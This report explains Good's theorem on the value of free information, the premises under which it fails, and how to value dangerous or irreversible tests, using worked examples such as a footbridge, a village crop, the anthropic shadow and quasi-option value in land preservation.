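# The value of information when gathering evidence is dangerous

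## Why is free evidence supposed never to hurt?

In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which an agent's expected utility rises if it can observe something before choosing, with the state of the world and the agent's options otherwise unchanged. For example, a surgeon might order a scan before operating, or an oil company might drill a test well before bidding for a field. The central result about gathering such information is Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse in expectation by observing free evidence before choosing than by choosing at once. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, express this as the proverb that you should look before you leap if looking is free.

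Some evidence, though, can be gathered only by taking the very risk in question. Someone without a guidebook or a laboratory can find out whether a wild mushroom is deadly by eating it. Nobody thinks Good's theorem makes this sensible. The theorem doesn't apply because one of its premises is false in this case, and we can identify that premise by going through the proof.

### The terms of the problem

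Suppose a walker comes to an old footbridge that is either sound or rotten. These two possibilities are the states, which are the facts she is unsure about and does not control. Her acts are crossing the bridge and taking the long way round. An act and a state together determine a consequence, and utility is a number for how good she considers that consequence. Say the long way round has a utility of 0, crossing a sound bridge has a utility of 10 because it saves an afternoon, and crossing a rotten one has a utility of −90.

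Her prior is the probability she gives each state before she looks at anything. Here it is 80% for sound and 20% for rotten. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the states' probabilities. Crossing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10, and the long way round has an expected utility of 0, so if she has to decide now, she walks round.

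Now suppose she has a pair of binoculars through which a sound bridge looks sound nine times in ten, and a rotten one looks rotten just as often. She updates by conditioning, the Bayesian rule that her new probability for a state is her old probability for that state given the observation. Out of 100 such bridges, 74 would look sound, and 72 of those would be sound. So if the bridge looks sound, her probability that it is sound rises to 72/74, or about 97%. If it looks rotten, that probability falls to 8/26, or about 31%.

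For an agent that acts repeatedly, a policy is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible history of actions and observations. For example, "use the binoculars, then cross only if the bridge looks sound" is a short policy. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each period of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two periods from now counts as 8.1 today.

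### The proof

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the argument much as Good did, using only sums and maxima. P(s) is the prior probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of act a in that state. The possible observations form a partition, meaning exactly one will occur. P(o | s) is the probability of observation o in state s.

Start with the value of choosing now. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility:

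maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

In any given state the probabilities of the various observations add up to 1, so it does no harm to split each term according to what the agent would have seen had she looked. Define

g(a, o) = Σₛ P(s) P(o | s) u(a, s)

This is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which o is there to be seen. The value of choosing now is then

maxₐ Σₒ g(a, o)

Next, the value of looking first. After seeing o, the agent conditions and picks the act that is best by her new probabilities P(s | o). To value this in advance, she weights each observation's best result by the probability P(o) of making that observation. By Bayes's theorem P(s | o) equals P(s) P(o | s) / P(o), so the P(o) cancels, and what remains is

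Σₒ maxₐ g(a, o)

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two expressions differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Call the best act for an uninformed agent a*. For every observation o, the largest g(a, o) is at least as large as g(a*, o), because a* is one of the acts being compared. Summing over all observations shows that the second expression is at least as large as the first.

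For the walker, the values of g are these:

| | Bridge looks sound | Bridge looks rotten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 5.4 | −15.4 | −10 |
| Walk round | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing now means picking one row and taking its total, and the better total is 0. Looking first means taking the best entry in each column, which gives 5.4 + 0 = 5.4. The value of information here is therefore 5.4, and if the binoculars were for hire, she should pay up to that amount. No experiment can be worth more than learning the true state for certain. This value of perfect information is 8, because she would cross in the 80% of cases where the bridge is sound, gain 10 each time, and never fall.

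The inequality is strict unless some single act is best whatever the agent observes. Suppose the binoculars were right only six times in ten. If the bridge looked sound, the walker's probability that it was sound would rise to about 86%, but with these stakes crossing is better than walking round only above 90%. She would walk round whatever she saw, so looking would have zero value, but not negative value.

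Ahmed and Salow explain why with the analogy of a government that wants to maximise total income and must choose one tax regime for the whole United States. If it could instead choose a separate regime for each State, it could do no worse, since it could still choose the same regime for all fifty. The States stand for possible observations, and the informed agent can choose an act for each. Ye makes a related point about options in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has two plans. Someone who will first see a forecast still has those two, which ignore the forecast, and gains two more that depend on it.

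The informed agent does not always end up better off, because true evidence can mislead, as Pettigrew (2024) stresses in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. In two cases out of a hundred, the footbridge is rotten but looks sound, and the walker with binoculars falls where the walker without them would have gone safely round. The claim is only that free evidence never leaves an agent worse off in expectation. By the walker's own prior, the 72 cases in which looking gets her across outweigh those two.

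"Free" is also a strong assumption. Ahmed and Salow take it to exclude any loss of money, time or opportunity. Skyrms describes an agent who can always get more free information and postpone her decision a little longer. If she always does so, she never acts. Good's theorem does not justify this policy, because it compares choosing now with gathering the evidence and then choosing, whereas this policy never reaches a choice.

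### Where the theorem came from

Good was trying to answer a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957, when he attacked the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. On that view, there is one correct probability that a racehorse called Eclipse will win given who the jockey is, and another given the jockey and everything else one knows. Ayer asked why anyone should bet on the second probability if both are correct. Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence requires using all the available evidence, but Ayer wanted a reason for it.

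Good's reason was practical, since a more informed choice has at least as high an expected utility as a less informed one. Strictly, that is a reason to gather new evidence, while Carnap's principle concerns evidence one already has. Torsell reports that Good connected the two by treating the evidence in hand as a record, and consulting the record as one more observation, which takes almost no effort. Good remarked that the link between Carnap's principle and rational choice had been "overlooked by seventeen distinguished philosophers of science", by which he meant Ayer and the people who discussed Ayer's paper.

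John Maynard Keynes had raised much the same question decades earlier, in 1921, and found it "highly perplexing". Frank Ramsey answered it later in the 1920s in a two-page manuscript note. Skyrms found the note among Ramsey's papers in 1986, and it was first published in 1990.

Ramsey's version of the argument is geometric. Let p be the walker's probability that the bridge is sound. Crossing is worth 100p − 90 and walking round is worth 0, so a graph of the value of her best act against p is flat at zero until p reaches 0.9 and rises after that. Looking moves p from 0.80 to either 0.97 or 0.31, with probabilities that keep the average at 0.80. Because the graph bends only upwards, the average of its heights at those two points is at least its height at 0.80, so looking, if it is free, can't lower the expected value of her best act. Ramsey drew the curve for a smooth range of acts, where any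 relevant evidence brings a gain.

The first published argument came from the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in the journal *Mind* in 1931. In Torsell's reconstruction, a bettor faces a long run of tosses with coins drawn from a bag, and each colour of coin has a different known bias. One version of the bettor knows only the average bias of the bag, and the other also sees each coin's colour. The second can always place the bet the first would place, and chooses a different one only when it looks better, so her total expected gain is at least as large. The statistician L. J. Savage proved a version of the result in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954, and Good credited two further partial forerunners.

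New proofs of this result still appear. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) contains a short proof that replaces a faulty statement in an earlier paper, as groundwork for markets in which buyers inspect information before they pay. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for an agent that acts step by step, in which the expected value of the best next action never falls when the agent can condition on more observations. This is a simple case of a broader theorem about comparing experiments, which David Blackwell published in 1951.

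### What the proof takes for granted

The algebra is not in doubt after this many independent proofs, but a premise can fail. Skyrms made three of the premises explicit: the agent maximises expected utility as Savage defined it, the experiment changes neither the relevant state nor the acts available afterwards, and the agent is certain that she will condition on the result and then choose the best act.

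Savage's expected utility theory gives the states the same probabilities whichever act is being considered. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, instead values an act using probabilities conditional on doing it, so an act can look good merely because it is evidence of a good outcome. Good's theorem then fails, and the standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and is otherwise empty. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, since doing so is evidence that it holds the million. If she is offered a free look inside it first, she knows that after looking she will take both boxes, whatever she sees, and that taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. So she declines to look. Pettigrew reports that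 Michael Nielsen has since shown that, within this broad family of theories, the theorem holds only for causal ones, in which supposing an act shifts the probability of each possible world onto worlds where the agent performs that act.

Free evidence can also hurt under theories that allow extra caution about risk. Ye gives the example of an agent choosing between two lotteries who follows Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, in which a small chance of a large prize counts for less than its probability. Before seeing any evidence, she prefers the safer lottery. One of the two possible results of a free experiment would make her switch to the riskier lottery, and the other would leave her indifferent. She currently considers that worse than simply taking the safer lottery, so she declines the experiment. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information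 can also be bad under a worst-case rule, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions, if the agent has to act on the signal. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) adds that the theorem also fails for some badly behaved priors over infinite sets of possibilities.

When a decision theory implies that people should sometimes avoid free evidence, many decision theorists count that against the theory. This response is reasonable, but it doesn't help with the premise about updating, because the problem with that premise arises within ordinary expected utility theory.

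Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example in which free evidence has negative expected value. Ann may bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, and she can see the first toss before deciding. She wins $1 if she is right and loses $2 if she is wrong, so betting is a bad idea. The tosses are independent, so seeing the first should make no difference. But Ann thinks there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, in which case a first toss of heads, for instance, would leave her 90% confident of tails on the second. She would then take a bet that she now values at −50 cents. Looking therefore loses her ε/2 dollars in expectation, with no compensating benefit. This holds even if she never commits the fallacy, as long as she isn't certain that she won't. In a variant where the first toss does carry information about the coin, looking is still a mistake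 if the chance that she will overreact and place a reckless bet exceeds one in seven.

Neth is right that nobody should be certain of reasoning well in future, so the theorem is never quite a guarantee for a real person. The size of the problem depends on the case. Suppose the walker worries that after a bad look she might talk herself into crossing anyway. Each lapse takes her from 0 to the −15.4 in the table, while the binoculars gain her 5.4, so it would make sense to leave them in her bag only if she expected to lapse more than a third of the time. The worry grows when the person who looks is not the person deciding whether to look. Good noted in 1974 that his argument does not carry over to deciding whether someone else should learn more before choosing.

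The proof also requires the possible observations to form a partition, meaning that they exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow describe a case that breaks this requirement, in which a glance at an unmarked clock tells the viewer where the hand is only to within one position on either side, so readings from neighbouring positions overlap. If the hand points to an odd number, two of the three positions left open are even, and if it points to an even number, two are odd. The glance therefore always favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?", and someone who plans to bet on that question does better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether perception ever works like this.

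All these failures concern the agent, whether in how she values acts, how she reasons, or what she can discern. The remaining premise is about the world. The proof uses the same P(s) and the same u(a, s) to calculate the value of choosing now and the value of looking first, and it maximizes over the same list of acts in both cases. For utilities, Ye says this requires that neither performing the experiment nor its result change the utility of any outcome in the later decision. The premise can fail if other people react to the fact that someone has looked, a point London and Mohseni trace to the economist Jack Hirshleifer in 1971.

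But the clearest violation doesn't depend on other people. Skyrms takes it from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the time comes to light it, Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry. Costello says he is, because he lit it a little while ago to check. His test was perfectly informative, but it used up the match, so the information was no longer of any use.

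A spent match is a small loss, but some tests risk much more. Suppose the walker has no binoculars and can learn whether the bridge will hold only by walking out on it. This test distinguishes a sound bridge from a rotten one better than the binoculars did, but if the bridge is rotten, she can no longer choose to walk round when she gets the result. An act like this is a dangerous test, meaning one that would show whether a warning of disaster is true and would bring about the disaster if it is. Good's theorem gives her no reason to walk out on the bridge, and the rest of this report is about how she should decide without the theorem.

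## What changes when the only informative act may be the disaster?

Skyrms's example of Costello's spent match violates the premise that a test leaves the world and the agent's options unchanged. An informative act can violate this premise in several ways, some much worse than others.

### What a test can take away

In the mildest violation, gathering evidence leaves the agent with all her options but makes each a little worse. Hiring binoculars takes money, and a biopsy carries a small risk of bleeding. Even a small loss like this can make information not worth gathering. Biologists had shown that the reproductive value of information to an organism is never negative, assuming that collecting it does the organism no harm. In *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, Field and Bonsall (2017) dropped that assumption and derived conditions under which the value is negative, so that the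 organism does better to stay ignorant. They suggest that this bears on how sleep evolved.

A test can also remove an option, as Costello's did. He was unharmed, and he could still do anything except light that match. How much he lost depends on his next best option, so if he had a second dry match, he would have lost almost nothing.

The worst case is a test that destroys the agent who would have used the result, such as eating a deadly mushroom. Such a test checks a disaster warning, a hypothesis that a particular act leads to a catastrophic and permanent loss.

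### Information minus harm

Good's theorem compares the value of choosing now, V₀, with the value of choosing after seeing free evidence, V₁. A dangerous test calls for a third quantity. Let V_T be the value of running the test and then choosing the best of whatever acts remain:

V_T = Σₒ max_{a ∈ A(o)} Σₛ P(s) P(o | s) u′(a, s)

Here A(o) is the list of acts still available after result o, and u′ gives the utilities as the test leaves them. If the test is free, A(o) is the original list and u′ is the original u, so V_T equals V₁. In general they differ, and the net value of the test is

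V_T − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) − (V₁ − V_T)

This equation only adds and subtracts V₁, but its two brackets measure different things. The first is the value of information, which is never negative by Good's theorem. The second is the expected harm, or how much worse it is to get the evidence from this test than to get the same evidence harmlessly. A lost option counts as harm, at the value it would have had for an agent who knew the result. So the net value of a test is the value of its information minus its expected harm, and Good's theorem doesn't establish which is larger.

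Learning for certain whether the footbridge is sound is worth 8 to the walker. If she learns it by walking out on the bridge, she has a 20% chance of a loss of 90 that she would otherwise have avoided, an expected harm of 18. The net value of learning it this way is −10.

She could have rejected this test without knowing how much it would reveal. Avriel and Williams (1970) noted that the expected value of perfect information is the most one should pay for any survey or investigation. The same limit applies to harm, so an agent should refuse any test whose expected harm exceeds it. The limit depends only on her prior and the stakes, so a better-designed experiment cannot raise it.

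An expected harm below the ceiling is not enough to justify a test. The walker's binoculars give information worth 5.4. If she could use them only from a crumbling ledge, with an expected harm of 6, she should not use them, because the harm would exceed the value of the information even though it is below the ceiling of 8.

### A village and a new crop

The footbridge example involves a single decision. To see how time matters, consider a village that plants every season and lives on a crop worth 0.9 a season. A new crop would be worth 1, but the village has been warned that the new crop carries a blight that would permanently ruin the soil, leaving every later season worth 0. The village assigns probability p to the warning being true. If it is true, planting a single trial plot once would spread the blight as surely as planting a full field. (The next section covers cases where a small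 trial is safer.)

We can put a whole lifetime on the same scale as a single season by adding up the value of every season, discounting later ones, and dividing by the sum of the discount weights. A village that gets 0.9 in every season then has a normalised lifetime value of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights add up to 100, so the first season has 1% of the total weight.

If the village switches to the new crop, its expected lifetime value is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p. This beats 0.9 only if p is below 0.1. If p is 0.2, switching is worth 0.80, so refusing is right.

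Now suppose a botanist can tell at a glance, without harm to anyone, whether the seed is blighted. The village then grows the new crop in the 80% of cases where the warning is false and keeps the old one otherwise, for an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. The information is worth 0.08. If the village instead finds out by planting, it gets the same information but suffers an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, for a net loss of 0.10. These are the walker's figures divided by 100, because the stakes have the same proportions.

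The result changes completely if the damage is less than total:

| How the village finds out | Lifetime value if the warning is false | Lifetime value if it is true | Expected value at p = 0.2 | Net value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't, and keeps the old crop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Free botanist | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | +0.08 |
| Planting, if blight costs one harvest | 1 | 0.891 | 0.978 | +0.078 |
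| Planting, if blight leaves land fit only for grazing | 1 | 0.6 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| Planting, if blight ruins the soil for ever | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

In the grazing case, the test permanently removes the option of farming, but the village has a fallback. The test breaks even if the fallback is worth 0.5, so at 0.6 it is slightly worthwhile. An irreversible test can therefore be worth running if the best remaining option is good enough.

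### When a test is only a gamble

Doctors have long had to decide whether to order tests that can injure the patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* sets two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test only if it is between them.

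The village would face thresholds of this kind if it could send the seed to a distant laboratory. Suppose the laboratory is always right and charges a fee worth 0.045 of the village's lifetime value. If p is below 0.05, the village should plant the new crop without testing, and if p is above 0.55, it should keep the old crop, because in both cases the fee exceeds the value of the information. Between those thresholds, it should pay for the test. This range narrows as the fee rises and disappears when the fee reaches 0.09. That is the most perfect information can be worth, and it is worth that much only at p = 0.1, where the two crops look equally good. This maximum is low because life with the old crop is already good. A village whose old crop was worth 0.99 could never gain as much as 0.01 from any investigation.

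The laboratory charges the same fee whether or not the seed is blighted, but planting does harm only if it is, so the expected harm is 0.9p. When p is above 0.1, this is more than the information is worth. When p is below 0.1, the information is worth exactly as much as the expected harm. So whatever the value of p, the village shouldn't plant the crop just to find out whether the seed is blighted. It should plant for the harvest if the warning is improbable enough, and otherwise not plant at all.

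Planting settles the question beyond doubt, but an answer is valuable to a decision-maker only if she can act differently depending on what it is. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and they argue that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing this. The villagers would like to grow the new crop if it is safe and the old crop if it isn't. Planting the new crop can't achieve that, because by the time they learn that the seed was blighted, neither crop will grow. Planting to find out therefore has the same consequences as planting without caring to find out, whether or not the seed is blighted.

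The argument holds only if there is no early sign of disaster. If blighted plants wilted a week before the soil was lost, and the villagers could dig them up in time, the test's result would have some value because they could act on it.

### Why patience helps only if the loss ends

Suppose again that the blight destroys only one harvest. If the warning is true, a village that tests gets nothing in the first season and returns to the old crop from the second, so its lifetime value is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. At p = 0.2, the expected value of testing is 0.978, about 0.078 more than never testing. The expected harm falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, and the village does almost as well as it would with the free botanist.

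With a discount factor γ, one lost season makes up a share 1 − γ of the village's life. The expected harm is therefore 0.9p(1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero as the village becomes more patient. The information stays worth 0.1(1 − p) however patient the villagers are, because once they know that the new crop is safe, they gain 0.1 in every later season. Setting the two equal gives the highest probability p that the warning is true at which the test is still worth taking. With a discount factor of 0.9 it is about 53%, with 0.99 about 92%, and with 0.999 about 99%. A very patient village should therefore test even a warning that it believes is almost certainly true, because it would lose only one season if the warning is true and would gain in every later season if it is false.

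At the other extreme, a village with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the coming harvest. Losing that season would be a total loss, so the village should refuse at any probability above 10%.

With permanent ruin, the threshold is 10% for every discount factor. A more patient village gives more weight to later seasons, and the increase is the same whether those seasons would bring a better crop or no crop at all. If the discounted values of the seasons are added up without dividing by the sum of the weights, a village with a discount factor of 0.99 has a future worth 90 to lose, and one with a discount factor of 0.999 has a future worth 900. The possible gain also rises tenfold, from 10 to 100, so the ratio of loss to gain stays the same.

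At p = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the test is worth taking only if the soil recovers within 58 seasons. With a discount factor of 0.999, the limit is 587 seasons. Enough patience makes the test worthwhile for any loss that eventually ends, but not for one that is permanent. This is why "try it and see" can be excellent advice for someone choosing restaurants with many dinners ahead of her, but having many dinners ahead is no reason to try the mushroom.

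### Is this only a hidden cost?

Some Bayesians would reply that none of this is an exception to Good's theorem. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes this reply as Bayesian lore, which holds that purported exceptions "are no exceptions at all" and merely involve a hidden cost to learning. Once that cost is identified, the agent weighs it against the benefit of a better choice, which Bayesian methods do very well.

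The reply is correct as a defence of the theorem. Good attached the condition that the cost of collecting and using the evidence, "although positive, can be ignored". The decomposition into information and harm also treats the disaster as a cost, and it uses only ordinary expected utility. A dangerous test doesn't refute Good's theorem, because it doesn't meet that condition.

The advice that people take from the theorem fails here. Savage's argument for the value of an observation, which Wheeler quotes, was that "the person is free to ignore the observation" and act as she would have done without it. Someone who has paid a laboratory fee can still do that, having lost only the fee. The villagers can ignore the news that their soil is dead, but they can't go back to growing the old crop in it. "Look before you leap" is useful advice only when looking and leaping are separate acts, and for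 the village they are the same act.

The word "cost" is also misleading because it suggests an amount everyone can know in advance, while the expected harm of a dangerous test depends on the question the test is meant to answer. Suppose one villager gives the warning a probability of 2% and another gives it 50%. They agree about what the laboratory charges, but the first puts the expected harm of planting at 0.018 and the second at 0.45. People who disagree can often at least agree to run an ordinary test. Here, the first villager thinks the test carries little risk, the second thinks it is ruinous, and each is right given his own probability. They can't settle the dispute by experiment, because they would first have to agree on whether the experiment is acceptable.

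Wheeler himself rejects the lore, for reasons unrelated to physical danger. One of his examples is a game from the economist Martin Osborne, in which two players don't know which of two equally likely states they are in. If both are ignorant, each gets 2. If the second player learns the state and the first knows that she has learned it, the first switches to a different move, and the second gets at most 1.5. She would have got 3 if the first player had not reacted. The information alone would therefore have gained her 1, but the first player's reaction lost her at least 1.5. A defender of the lore can call this loss a hidden cost of the information, but it is a strange sort of cost, because the information itself is free and the harm comes from the first player knowing that she has it.

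### What survivors can report

A village that won't plant could be misled if it tries to learn from villages that did, because only the survivors can report what happened. Suppose 1,000 villages each plant a different new crop despite a warning about it, and 20% of the warnings are true. A traveller who later asks how it went will find 800 thriving villages, where every warning was false, and nobody left to interview in the other 200. The average value among the survivors is 1, compared with 0.9 for villages that never took the risk, so she might conclude that planting pays and warnings are nonsense. But the average over all 1,000 villages is 0.80, which is worse than not planting.

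She mistakenly treats the survivors as a fair sample of everyone who planted. She could correct for this bias if she knew how many villages had started out, or if she counted the ruins. A similar bias affects any record of a dangerous act that only survivors can contribute to, such as folk wisdom about which mushrooms are good to eat.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that humanity is in a position like this when it estimates natural risks from the geological record. In the paper's simplest model, P is the probability that a catastrophe such as a huge volcanic eruption happened in some past period, and Q is the probability that humans would have survived it. Given that humans are here, the probability that it happened is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, and the true probability is 5.5 times higher. That ratio grows without limit as Q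 falls to zero, and the paper concludes that historical estimates deserve "no confidence" for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that survival is itself evidence about risk. If it were not, surviving a long run of dangerous tests would be no evidence that the tests were safe. The paper contrasts two studies of whether a Mediterranean diet protects the heart. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet will find that none of them has died of a heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, since he would have found some centenarians however bad the diet was. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it. The first study is biased because it chose people who had already survived.

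On Thomas's argument, survivors should indeed expect to find eruptions in about 1/11 of their past periods if the true chance is one half per period. But someone reading the geological record knows the frequency and wants to infer the chance. Suppose she finds eruptions in about one period in eleven. A world with a true chance of one half would have had a 55% chance of surviving each period, and about six chances in a million of surviving twenty. A world with a true chance of 1/11 would have had about an 18% chance of surviving twenty. Long survival is therefore strong evidence against the dangerous world, and Thomas shows that this cancels the bias in the survivors' record. Once the number of eruptions is known, the fact that none of them was fatal gives no further information about how often they occur. With a long enough record, the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

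An obvious objection is that people on Earth could not have observed their own extinction. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who studies the same record from a safe distance. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, but she finds that it hasn't. She has the same evidence about eruptions as someone on Earth, so both should reach the same estimate. Thomas acknowledges that the weakest point is his assumption that people in ordinary situations should match their degrees of belief to known chances, whatever would follow for an imaginary person who doesn't yet know who or where she is. Other philosophers who work on such puzzles disagree. His position still seems better, because the alternative would make ordinary reasoning about a coin toss depend on how many people will exist as a result.

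So a village can learn from its own survival. Suppose the blight, if the seed carries it, has a 10% chance each season of taking hold and ruining the soil. A village that gives the warning a 20% chance of being true and then brings in twenty good harvests should lower that probability to about 3%. The traveller who visits the village only because it is still standing, and doesn't know how many others planted, can't draw the same conclusion about new crops in general. The harvests give the villagers a good reason to plant for a twenty-first season, but they should have refused to plant for the first, when they had no harvests to go on and the probability was still 20%.

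## Does irreversibility favour waiting or a small trial?

A village that refuses to plant the new crop this season can still plant it next season. If botanists might learn more about the blight in the meantime, waiting is better than refusing for ever. The village could also try the seed in one corner of a field, if the blight would stay there. Economists have studied waiting and small trials since the 1970s, mostly by asking whether to develop or preserve a piece of wild land.

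### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that its owner can develop now or later but can never restore. Nobody yet knows how valuable the land will be if left wild. If information about this will arrive later, the chance to use it adds to the value of preserving the land now. They called this added value quasi-option value. Claude Henry published much the same result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect, meaning that the prospect of learning more shifts today's best choice towards keeping options open.

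Suppose a government owns a forested valley that would make good farmland. Crops would be worth 3 over the coming decade and 14 from then on. The forest would yield nothing in the coming decade. After that, it would be worth 24 if it contains a plant with a valuable medical use and 0 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. These figures allow for discounting.

| Plan | Plant is there | Plant is not there | Expected value |
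|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Keep the forest for ever | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Keep it for a decade, then clear | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Keep it for a decade, learn the truth, then choose | 24 | 14 | 19 |

If the government will learn nothing during the decade, it should clear the valley now. If botanists will settle the question by the end of the decade, it should wait. Let F be the later value of the forest and C the later value of the crops. The quasi-option value is

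QOV = E[max(F, C)] − max(E[F], C) = 19 − 14 = 5

Both terms assume that the government keeps the forest for the first decade and then makes the best choice it can. In the first term it knows F when it chooses, and in the second it doesn't. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove that the difference is never negative, using the same fact about averages and maxima that Good's theorem relies on. There is no matching term for clearing now, because once the forest is gone the botanists' report can't change anything.

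Quasi-option value is larger than the value of information, which is only 2 here. Without the botanists the government would clear the valley and get 17, and with them it gets 19. Quasi-option value is larger because it compares two governments that have both kept the forest, although the one that expects no news would have done better to clear it. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, treats it as a tax that would correct a planner who ignores the chance that he will learn more. Such a planner thinks clearing now beats waiting by 17 to 14, and a tax of 5 on clearing would change his mind. The right tax equals the expected loss from cases where the planner would want to undo the clearing and couldn't. Here there is a 50% chance of losing 10 (24 − 14), so the tax is 5.

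Cost–benefit analysts often make a cruder comparison, between doing a project now and never doing it. In the valley, clearing now is worth 5 more than never clearing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that clearing now is justified only if this margin exceeds the quasi-option value plus the gain from being able to clear later even without new information. That gain is 14 − 12 = 2, so the margin would have to be more than 7.

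An irreversible act can still be the right choice. If the first decade's crops were worth 6, clearing now would be worth 20, while waiting would still be worth 19. The quasi-option value would still be 5, but that would no longer justify waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann also worked through a partly hypothetical case about a perennial wild relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.111 billion and of preserving it at $0.763 billion, but the chance to learn whether breeders could use the plant added $0.328 billion to the value of preservation. The effect is not always important in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica. In that study, quasi-option value favoured more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary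 questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

The OECD chapter points out that delay can be irreversible too. A government that postpones cuts in greenhouse gas emissions avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. So the argument favours whichever choice is easier to correct, which isn't always doing nothing.

The irreversibility effect holds most reliably when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits are proportional to the area developed. In 1980 Larry Epstein showed that other cases need a further condition. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) states this condition in terms of how much a little more development today changes the best value attainable tomorrow. If this marginal effect is a concave function of the decision-maker's later beliefs (its graph bends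 downwards), better information reduces development today or leaves it unchanged. If it is convex, better information increases development today or leaves it unchanged.

One example is a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, the firm buys more machines when it expects to learn the price before hiring. Narain and colleagues reply that the irreversibility effect still holds in this example under a broader definition of flexibility, and that true exceptions are probably rare. Their defence is persuasive for many investments, but it assumes that the information will arrive whatever the decision-maker does.

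### When only clearing reveals anything

Waiting has no quasi-option value if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. The village is in this position if it can check the seed only by planting it. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, independently raised this problem for land. They found that if information comes only from development, developing some of the land now can be best.

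Suppose botanists can search the valley only where loggers have opened up the forest. If the government keeps the whole forest, it learns nothing, and the best it can do is clear it later, for a value of 14. Freeman assumed that any clearing, however small, reveals everything. If the government clears 1% of the valley, it gets 1% of 17 and 99% of 19, or 18.98. Clearing a tenth of 1% is worth 18.998. The value keeps rising as the strip shrinks but drops to 14 if the government clears nothing, so the government should clear the smallest strip it can.

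This result depends on Freeman's assumption that felling the first tree yields as much knowledge as clearing the whole valley. Knowledge therefore jumps as soon as any clearing begins, while the loss from clearing shrinks with the size of the strip. By clearing a tiny strip, the government can get complete information with almost no loss.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985, published 1987), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agreed with the logic but doubted that it applied often. It fits oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. But most decisions about wild land depend on what the land is worth if left alone, and a research programme can usually investigate that without development. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, added that preservation will often increase learning, which strengthens the case for waiting.

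Fisher and Hanemann argued that even where development is the only source of information, the right amount depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish. Freeman assumed the extreme case, in which all the returns come at the start. If they come more gradually, it may be best to develop a substantial part of the land.

### Learning by waiting and by acting

Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, built a model in which information may arrive either way. Let c be the share of the land that the owner preserves in the first period. The probability that the truth comes out before the second period is

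π = q + λ(1 − c)

Here q is the probability that the information comes out whatever the owner does, and λ is the extra probability from developing all the land. Drilling is an example, since a deeper well is more likely to show whether there is oil. But felling a few trees reveals little about whether clearing a forest would drive a species extinct.

In the valley, cleared land is worth 17. Forest that the government keeps is worth 19 if the news arrives and 14 if it doesn't, so the expected value of keeping a share c is

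V(c) = 17(1 − c) + c[19π + 14(1 − π)] = 17 + c(5π − 3)

The 5 is the quasi-option value, and the 3 is the decade of crops that the government gives up. If news comes only with time, π equals q and V(c) is a straight line, so clearing part of the forest is never better than both extremes. The government should keep the whole forest if q is above 0.6 and clear it all if q is below 0.6.

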